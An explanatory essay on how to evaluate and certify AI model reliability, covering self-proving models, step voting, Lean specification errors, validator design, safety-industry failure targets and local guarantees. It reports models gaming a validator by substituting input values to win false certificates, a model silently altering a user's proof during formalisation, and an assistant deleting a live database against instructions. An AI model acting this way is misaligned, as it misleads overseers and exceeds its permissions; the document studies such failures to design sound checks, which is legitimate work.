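A model can also supply evidence with each answer. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024), Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser, Orr Paradise and Guy Rothblum trained models to convince a fixed verifier that their outputs are correct. Their definition requires the model to succeed with high probability on inputs from a given distribution, but it requires the verifier to reject wrong answers on every input, whichever model produced them.

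One of their examples is the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 84 and 60, the model answers 12 and adds the coefficients −2 and 3. The verifier checks that 12 divides both numbers and that

$$(-2)\times 84 + 3 \times 60 = 12.$$

Since 3 × 84 − 4 × 60 = 12, any common divisor of 84 and 60 also divides 12, so none can be larger than 12. A model that wrongly answers 6 can't find whole-number coefficients that give 6, because every whole-number combination of 84 and 60 is a multiple of 12.

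Here the evidence is a single message, but the verifier can also ask a series of questions, which makes the exchange an interactive proof. According to *State of the Art Report* (2023), Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that every problem in the class PSPACE has an interactive proof. These problems can be solved with a reasonable amount of memory but may take an enormous amount of time. The prover in this theorem can use unlimited computing power, so the result doesn't imply that a trained model could find convincing replies.

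*Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) notes that self-proving models rely on hand-designed verifiers, and studies learned verifiers instead. Learning could extend the approach to tasks that nobody has specified, but a learned verifier may be sound only on average. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) considers a human verifier, who may also make mistakes, and examines whether earlier methods limit false acceptance for every strategy or only the average error over tasks.

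Having to produce evidence as well as an answer makes the model's task harder and can lower coverage. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* therefore uses one model, the solver, to find the answer and a second to translate the solution into a form that the verifier can check, without changing the answer.

### Voting over a million steps

Meyerson and colleagues used voting instead of a verifier to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The puzzle requires moving a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for 20 disks has $2^{20} - 1$, or 1,048,575, moves. Language models of 2025 usually failed with more than five or six disks.

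The researchers gave each move to a fresh call of a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, along with the general strategy, the previous move and the current position. They sampled answers until one was $k$ votes ahead of every other. Suppose that the model is right with probability $p$ and that there is only one rival answer. Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins, and swap every vote. The wrong answer then wins by the same margin. Since the winner always has exactly $k$ more votes than the loser, the first sequence is $(p/(1-p))^k$ times as likely as the second. The right answer therefore wins with probability

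$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}.$$

Applied to all 1,048,575 moves, this formula gives the following chances of finishing without an error:

| Lead required ($k$) | 99.9% accuracy per vote | 99% accuracy per vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no vote) | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 2 | 35% | practically 0 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 34% |
| 4 | over 99.99% | 98.9% |

The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. With $k = 3$, the system made every move correctly.

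The calculation assumes that errors on the same step are independent across votes, and that the right answer is the most likely one at every step. A single step in a million that breaks the second assumption can ruin the solution. If the model is right only 40% of the time on that step and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer, requiring a lead of three votes produces the right answer 23% of the time, and a lead of ten only 1.7%.

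An early test supported the assumption, since two runs on 10,000 random steps had no errors in common. In the full run, however, shared errors were more frequent than expected. If every step had been equally difficult, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two steps, but this happened much more often when the researchers allowed long answers. Discarding badly formatted and very long answers reduced the number of shared errors, though one step still took 18 rounds of voting.

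Self-correction gets the independence it needs by choosing new random inputs, whereas this system repeats the same question and relies on the model's errors varying. The system also relies on someone dividing the task into small steps. A short program could produce every move in this puzzle, so the experiment tests whether the system can carry out a known procedure, not whether it can find one.

### Mistakes in the specification

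Even a perfect verifier checks only the formal statement it is given. Lean's manual warns that a successful check is meaningful only if that statement corresponds to the intended one. Xena gives the example of a Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem stating that $a^n + b^n \ne c^n$ for all natural numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ and $n$ with $n \ge 3$. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, so $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$ is a counterexample. This mistake does little harm, because a sound kernel will never accept a proof of a false statement.

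A mistake that makes the statement too easy is more dangerous. *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) deliberately misstates Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The misstated version requires the primes' sum minus the even number to be 0, instead of requiring the two to be equal. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so $6 - 20$ counts as 0 and the primes 3 and 3 satisfy the statement for 20. They satisfy it for every even number from 6 upwards, although they add up only to 6. Six kernels correctly accepted the proof, because the statement as written was true.

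Trying the statement on the number 20 exposes the error, so testing is still useful for specifications. But some statements are too long to test this way. Xena describes a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a central theorem of algebra, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions carefully. The best evidence that the statement was right was the existence of a proof.

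Software can stop a model from substituting a different theorem for the one it was asked to prove. Lean's Comparator tool takes the theorem from one file and the untrusted proof from another, along with a list of permitted axioms, and checks that the proof establishes that theorem using only those axioms. It doesn't check whether the theorem expresses what its author meant.

The OpenAI release gives a rough idea of how often formal code falls short of the claim it accompanies. Of the 290 results with Lean code, Xena counts about 38, or 13%, whose code does not state the paper's main theorem. That 13% isn't a rate of translation errors, because OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem. Some files contain only intermediate results, and the Xena post suggests that OpenAI may have published the collection before all the formal versions were complete. Scores on benchmarks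 such as Lean's formalisation leaderboard don't measure translation errors either. People review each formal problem before publication, so the scores reflect how many correctly stated theorems a system can prove, which is a form of coverage.

A correct theorem can also come with a faulty written proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a true inequality,

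$$x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 \ge 0 \quad\text{for } x \ge -1,$$

with a proof that wrongly factorised the left-hand side as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$. Asked to turn this proof into Lean, the model silently used the right factors, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, and Lean accepted the result. The theorem is true, but the check gives no support to the proof that the user wrote.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's 2026 proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids can break down in finite time. One estimate in the paper needs four additional derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version needs five and is therefore weaker. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim the written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem itself. The mismatch is harmless for a user who needs only the theorem, but it matters to a mathematician who wants to reuse the paper's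 stronger estimate.

They also prove that no algorithm can resolve the ambiguities in every mathematical text, even given a solution to the halting problem. The result concerns all possible texts, so it doesn't determine how often translation fails on ordinary ones. Everyday language is even harder to formalise, because it leaves so much unstated. György and colleagues cite formal systems as evidence that error-free deduction is possible, but note that such a system can't derive "my house has windows" from "all buildings have windows" unless somebody has added the rule that every house is a building.

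### Who supplies the values

A verifier with correct rules can still certify the wrong thing if the model controls what the verifier checks. In *Structural Certification for Reliable Physical Design with Language Models* (June 2026), Vyas and Stoev combined language models with programs that apply known physical equations. The model proposes a design, and the program certifies it or reports which requirement it violates. The study covered five fields, including drone design and electronics, with 50 achievable goals and 25 impossible ones.

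One impossible goal was to verify that two stars of 36 and 29 solar masses have a "chirp mass" of 50 solar masses. This quantity, which astronomers use to describe gravitational waves, is

$$\frac{(m_1 m_2)^{3/5}}{(m_1+m_2)^{1/5}},$$

or about 28.1 for these stars. The first validator let the model enter the masses along with the claimed result. The model could replace the two masses with a pair that really does have a chirp mass of 50, and the validator then certified a correct calculation about the wrong stars. In a closer look at three such astrophysics goals, the model obtained a false certificate in 10 of 15 trials.

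The stricter validator reads the fixed masses from the goal and calculates the chirp mass itself. The model can choose only the quantities that the goal leaves open.

| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible goals falsely certified, model supplies the values | 2 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Impossible goals falsely certified, validator derives the values | 0 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| Achievable goals solved without a validator | 26 of 50 | 26 of 50 |
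| Achievable goals certified | 44 of 50 | 33 of 50 |

No failures in 25 trials would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 12%, by the rule of three. The design is stronger evidence, since the model cannot write the values it would need to falsify. The same principle applies to a refund agent, where the payment software should read the amount a customer paid from the shop's own records and not from the agent's message.

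The certificates cover only successful designs. When a model's attempts keep failing for the same physical reason, the system reports that the goal is impossible. With Gemini, it wrongly reported this for one of the 50 achievable goals. Several failed attempts are evidence that a goal is impossible, but they don't prove it.

A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, obtained no false certificates even from the weaker validator, but only because it never completed the procedure on any of the 25 impossible goals. A certified design also satisfies only the program's equations, which may be incomplete. Vyas and Stoev give the example of a drug formulation that meets the standard theory of particle clumping but fails in the laboratory because the theory leaves out forces between water molecules and the particles.

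## Which evaluation suits which use?

The right evaluation depends on the task and on what happens when the model makes a mistake. Checking each output works well when someone can write down the requirements an output must meet, which is not possible for every task.

### Six questions to ask

An exact certificate requires a rule that specifies the correct answer, or the forbidden act, for every valid input. Without such a rule, an average rating is the natural measure. In many tasks, a rule covers only part of the output. For example, nobody can define the best summary of a contract, but every sum of money in the summary should match the contract.

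The choice of evaluation depends partly on whether the domain is closed, meaning that the developer can state in advance which inputs the system will accept. Pairs of 32-bit numbers form a closed domain, while customers' emails form an open one. A developer can sometimes close a domain by replacing free text with a form and rejecting anything that doesn't fit, which makes exhaustive testing and proof possible. In an open domain, a test result is a guide only to inputs that resemble the tested ones.

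Average-case evaluation suits uses where losses average out. For example, a shop that makes thousands of small, unrelated mistakes can predict their total cost and include it in its prices. A hospital has more reason to use worst-case certification, because a thousand correct prescriptions don't make up for one patient's death.

If one wrong step ruins a long task, the tester should run whole tasks, because many of them can fail even when the error rate per step is low.

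Might someone seek out the bad input? If so, its frequency in testing no longer matters, because an attacker can send it every time.

The choice of evaluation depends partly on whether a person or program can check the output before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues mention an AI assistant from the company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to. A check could have prevented the deletion only if it ran beforehand.

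### What a failure costs

Suppose people use a system a million times and it fails once in 100,000 uses, so the expected number of failures is ten. If each failure costs $100, the total is $1,000, or a tenth of a cent per use. If each costs $1 billion, the total is $10 billion, or $10,000 per use. The failure rate is the same in both cases, so deciding whether the system is good enough also requires knowing how much a failure costs.

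If each use brings a benefit $b$ and each failure costs $c$, the system is worthwhile on average when its failure rate is below $b/c$. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence takes about

$$n \approx \frac{3c}{b}$$

clean random tests. For a benefit of $1 per use, that is 300 tests if a failure costs $100, and three billion if it costs $1 billion. Random testing is therefore a practical way to justify cheap failures, while very expensive ones call for evidence of another kind.

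A system can also pass an expected-loss test but violate a hard limit. Suppose the billion-dollar failure happens only once in ten billion uses. Over a million uses, the expected loss is $100,000, well below the $1 million in benefits, and the chance of any failure is one in 10,000. A hard limit on this failure would still rule out the system, because the failure is possible.

One reason for such limits is that a company worth $100 million cannot pay for a billion-dollar accident, so most of the loss would fall on people who never shared the benefits. Another is that testing cannot confirm a rate of one in ten billion. If the true rate is one in a million, the expected loss is $1 billion. But a limit that permits no risk would rule out nearly every useful system, so it makes sense to reserve hard limits for a short list of acts.

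The expected loss also changes if someone causes failures deliberately. At $100 per failure, the company should expect to lose about $1,000 with the original system. If a customer finds one wording that always makes the system fail and uses it 10,000 times, the company loses $1 million.

### Assisting a person or acting alone

Rabanser and colleagues recommend requiring higher reliability from agents with more autonomy. A programmer who uses a coding assistant can read each suggestion and reject the bad ones, but when a customer-service agent works alone, nobody catches its mistakes before they take effect. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may therefore be useful as an assistant but unacceptable without supervision.

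How much a human reviewer helps depends on how many errors they notice. If an agent fails on 10% of tasks and the reviewer catches nine in ten of those failures, the agent still fails unnoticed on 1% of tasks. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is cautious about designs that rely on the crew to respond to a fault. Under its guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the manufacturer has to verify that the system gives a warning, that the crew will recognise it, and that they can realistically respond in time. The FAA does not consider it feasible to put a probability on crew errors.

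A developer can also let the agent act alone on some tasks and send the rest to a person. Rabanser and colleagues suggest using the agent's confidence to choose, for example by automating only the half of tasks on which it is most confident. This requires the agent to be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong, an ability that had improved on only one of their two benchmarks.

### How safety industries set targets

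Industries that run dangerous machinery accept failures up to a stated rate, which is lower when the consequences are worse. They also require evidence about the design, but rarely proof that a failure is impossible.

For large aircraft, the FAA guidance gives rates on the order of $10^{-3}$ per flight hour or less for minor failure conditions, $10^{-5}$ for major ones, $10^{-7}$ for hazardous ones and $10^{-9}$ for catastrophic ones, which cause several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that the catastrophic rate comes from an overall objective of less than one fatal accident caused by aircraft systems per ten million hours. If about 100 different failure conditions could cause such an accident, the limit for each is a hundredth of that rate, or $10^{-9}$ per hour.

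The standard IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in industry, such as one that shuts down a plant when the pressure gets too high. The 1997 text from the International Electrotechnical Commission, IEC (1997), defines four safety integrity levels, and the current edition keeps the same ranges:

| Safety integrity level | Average probability of failing when needed (systems that act rarely) | Probability of a dangerous failure per hour (systems in frequent or continuous use) |
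|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

Rabanser and colleagues say level 4 requires a failure probability below one in 100,000. The standard requires only a probability below one in 10,000, and one in 100,000 is the lowest target it allows for a single system.

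Butler and Finelli's calculations showed that nobody can demonstrate a failure rate of $10^{-9}$ per hour by running the finished system. Engineers instead calculate the rate from the probabilities of individual failures. In an example from the FAA, a catastrophe requires two failures, one of which may already be present unnoticed. If the hidden failure is present at most a thousandth of the time and the other occurs once in a million hours, the two coincide at most about once in a billion hours. Both figures are far easier to measure than the combined rate.

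The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. For two safety systems to count as independent, the IEC text requires them to work in different ways, use different technologies and share no parts whose failure could endanger both. They must also be physically separate and have no common procedures for operation, maintenance or testing. If they don't meet these conditions, a developer can try to show by analysis that they are independent enough. Two language models that check each other's work would hardly meet the conditions, since they use the same technology and often fail on the same prompts.

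Some requirements apply alongside the tolerated rate, whatever the calculated rate is. The FAA guidance requires designers to assume that any single component can fail on any flight, and to ensure that such a failure does not cause a catastrophe. It allows only narrow exceptions, such as physically implausible failures.

Software mistakes need different evidence because they come from design, not wear. According to the IEC text, engineers can calculate reliability only for hardware, so they rely on qualitative methods and judgement for design errors. The FAA guidance recommends "development assurance" for systems too complex to test exhaustively. Developers check that the requirements are complete and correct, that the design meets them, and that it stops faults from spreading. The worse the possible consequences, the more rigorous this work has to be. Meeting the numerical targets provides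 only part of the evidence a design needs for approval.

A language model is hard to fit into this scheme because its weights come from training rather than a written design. The standards are beginning to cover such systems. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* lists a third edition of IEC 61508 as expected in early 2027. Draft text from BSI, the UK's standards body, extends the scope to two classes of AI software, but covers one of them only when additional requirements from another document are also applied.

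### Four uses

Suppose a company uses a model to summarise its internal reports. No rule fixes the best summary, the reports can be about anything, and a poor summary usually wastes only a few minutes. The company can draw a random sample of recent reports and ask staff whether each summary is acceptable. With 400 ratings, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of about 7 percentage points, which is enough for this purpose. The company should repeat the survey when the reports change. If a doctor relies on a summary to list a patient's allergies, however, a single omission could be fatal. That part of the task has a definite rule, and a program can check that every allergy in the patient's record appears in the summary.

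Income tax calculations must be exact. A tax schedule fixes the tax on every taxable income, and a form with fields for the year, the filing status and the income limits the possible inputs. A low average error doesn't help someone whose tax is wrong, and some taxpayers arrange their income to fall just below a threshold. Random testing is a poor choice because a sample of 10,000 whole-dollar incomes up to two million dollars has only about a 0.5% chance of including any particular income. A computer can check all two million in seconds, so the best solution is an ordinary program, tested on every income or proved correct.

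The model is still needed to read the taxpayer's documents and decide what counts as income. This domain is open, and the rules leave room for judgement. The developer can measure the average error on a sample of real returns and send doubtful cases to an accountant. A single accuracy figure for the whole service would mix an exact calculation with an inexact reading of documents.

An agent with a spending limit needs a stronger safeguard than testing. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline agent that must never process a refund above $500 without a supervisor. The rule covers every conversation, customers have a reason to look for wording that gets around it, and the money may be hard to recover. The payment software should therefore enforce the limit. The check needs only a few facts, such as the amount, the supervisor's approval and the total already paid on the booking.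 Without the total, the agent could pay $300 twice. Such a check is simple enough to prove correct, and the limit holds however often the agent makes mistakes.

The developer still has to find out whether the agent pays the right people. Repeated runs measure how consistently it does so, and deliberate attempts to trick it can expose weaknesses. Violations should be counted even when they cause no harm. In another example from Rabanser and colleagues, the airline agent skips an identity check because the caller has already given a booking reference. The caller is genuine, so nothing goes wrong, but anyone who guesses a reference could get past the agent in the same way.

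A proof assistant can check a mathematical proof before anyone relies on it. Failed attempts waste only computing time, and errors do not compound unnoticed because the kernel checks every step. A developer can therefore compare models by pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, although this measure would be dangerous for the spending agent. Human effort should go into checking that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem. A second, independent kernel is worthwhile if the model may have searched for any proof that the software accepts.

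### What each method can support

| Method | Claim it supports | What it assumes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tests of a finished model | Average error on one distribution is below a limit, with stated confidence | Independent inputs from the distribution in use; accurate grading | Rare faults; inputs that become more common |
| Distribution-level certificate from training data | The same, for a model trained on those data | One fixed source of inputs; a short description of what training changed | The same; the bound may also be too loose to use |
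| Tests on many benchmarks | Average error is below a limit on every mixture of the benchmarks | Future inputs resemble some mixture | Inputs unlike those in any benchmark |
| Repeated runs (pass^k) | How often the agent completes tasks like those tested on every run | The same settings and conditions as in use | Other tasks and wordings; behaviour that changes outside tests |
| Deliberate search for failures | One confirmed failure disproves the claim that the model follows the rule | A reliable way to recognise a failure | Faults that the search was not designed to find |
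| Testing every input | The model is right on the whole domain | A small, closed domain; a deterministic model that stays unchanged; trusted answers | Inputs outside the domain |
| Formal proof about a model | The model meets its specification throughout a stated domain | Sound proof software; arithmetic that matches the proof | Mistakes in the specification; inputs outside the domain |
| Automatic check of each output | The system releases no answer that breaks the specification | A sound verifier that the model cannot bypass or feed false data | Mistakes in the specification; how often users get no answer |
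| Human review before an output takes effect | Fewer errors take effect | Reviewers with enough time and knowledge | Errors that look plausible |

A developer can combine evaluations from several rows. The tax service, for example, needs an exact test of the calculation, random tests of how the model reads documents, and human review of difficult cases.

### The dispute over exactness

Inexact models are acceptable for many purposes under this way of choosing. György and colleagues argue that deductive reasoning is different, because every step and conclusion has to be correct. Designers of exact models would also not have to decide which failures are acceptable, a question that György and colleagues think has no perfect answer.

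Results from late 2026 support the view that larger models and better training are already removing the errors that matter in practice. GPT-6.2 Astra made one error in 960 answers on the mathematical and algorithmic tasks of *Humanity's First Exam*. This progress greatly widens the range of sensible uses. If each use is worth $1, cutting the failure rate from 1% to 0.01% raises the tolerable cost of a failure from $100 to $10,000. A $1 billion failure would still far exceed that limit, and the calculation assumes that nobody deliberately looks for failures. György and colleagues add that exactness becomes a safety concern as people give models more freedom to act.

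Another objection is that people make mistakes too, as they did on the short problems of *Humanity's First Exam*. Comparing a model with people is fair when it takes over a person's work, but a model that replaces a calculator should be as reliable as a calculator. Copies of one deterministic model also all make the same mistakes, unlike a group of clerks, so anyone who discovers a mistake can exploit it in every copy.

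György and colleagues defend exactness as a goal against critics who doubt it is useful if nobody can verify it. They argue that researchers can make progress on finding a method that learns exact rules without solving the separate problem of confirming that it has succeeded. Developers can also make verification easier, for instance by having the model answer in a fixed format.

Others would use the model only to translate questions into formal language and leave the deduction to formal software. György and colleagues accept that this helps, but point out that the translation then has to be flawless. They cite a 2025 system that correctly translated 76% of problems that resembled its training data and 46% of those that did not. Translation has improved since then, but a mistranslated question still leads to a wrong answer even when the deduction is correct.

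Worst-case demands can also be too strict. Rabanser and colleagues note that a brainstorming tool that gives the same ideas every time is consistent but not much use. Other worst-case questions take too much computation to answer. Marzari, Leofante and colleagues (2024), in *Rigorous Probabilistic Guarantees for Robust Counterfactual Explanations*, consider a bank that tells a rejected applicant what to change to get a loan, and ask whether this advice would still work after every possible small change to the bank's model. Deciding whether some small change would invalidate the advice is NP-complete, so no method is likely to be fast in every case. They instead use sampling to give a probabilistic guarantee.

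### Local guarantees

A guarantee that covers everything may also be uninformative. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, make this objection for agents that pursue goals with many steps. A uniform guarantee with tolerance $\delta$ would require that, for every goal $g$,

$$\Pr(\text{the agent achieves } g) \ge (1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi} \Pr(\text{strategy } \pi \text{ achieves } g).$$

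They prove that no such guarantee with $\delta$ below 1 can hold for goals of every length if the agent is less than optimal. The proof covers deterministic agents whose choices depend only on the goal and the current state. Long goals are demanding because small shortfalls compound. An agent that is 99% as likely as the best strategy to complete one step is less than 1% as likely to complete 500 such steps in a row. A single weak step can therefore determine the worst case, even if the agent never needs that step for its actual work.

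Lu and colleagues propose certifying individual steps instead. Suppose a key opens a door on 70% of attempts, and a tester wants to know whether the agent's choices reflect this. The tester lets the agent choose between two goals, exactly $r$ openings in 100 attempts or exactly $r+1$. The larger number is more likely when $(r+1)/101$ is below 0.7, so an agent that knows the odds prefers it up to $r = 69$ and switches to the smaller one at $r = 70$. From this switching point, the tester estimates the probability behind the agent's choices as $70.5/101$, or about 0.698.

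For a certified step with true probability $P$, the estimate $\hat{P}$ from $n$ attempts satisfies

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \frac{1}{2(n+1)(1-2\delta)} + \frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}\,P(1-P),$$

where $\delta$ is now the tolerance on goals that test only this step, and has to be below one half. With 100 attempts and $\delta = 0.01$, the estimate for the door is within about 0.7 percentage points of the truth.

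The researchers tested the idea in a simulated maze with 625 positions. When they placed a key and a door at certified steps, the agent consistently found nearly optimal routes. When they placed a pen and paper at steps that had failed certification, it behaved erratically and often got stuck in loops. The agent was a simple route planner with an incomplete map, so the experiment is only weak evidence about language models.

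The impossibility result applies only to agents that fall short of optimal, so it does not count against exactness. It gives György and colleagues some support, because it shows that a small shortfall can grow large on a long task. If tasks have a fixed maximum length, a useful uniform guarantee may still be possible.

Local certificates suit a system whose critical steps are known, such as the payment step of a refund agent. But the tester also needs to know the true probability for each step they certify, which usually requires a simulator or good records. Lu and colleagues therefore call their method a "scoped audit". If an attacker steers the agent towards an uncertified step, the certificates for the other steps give no protection.
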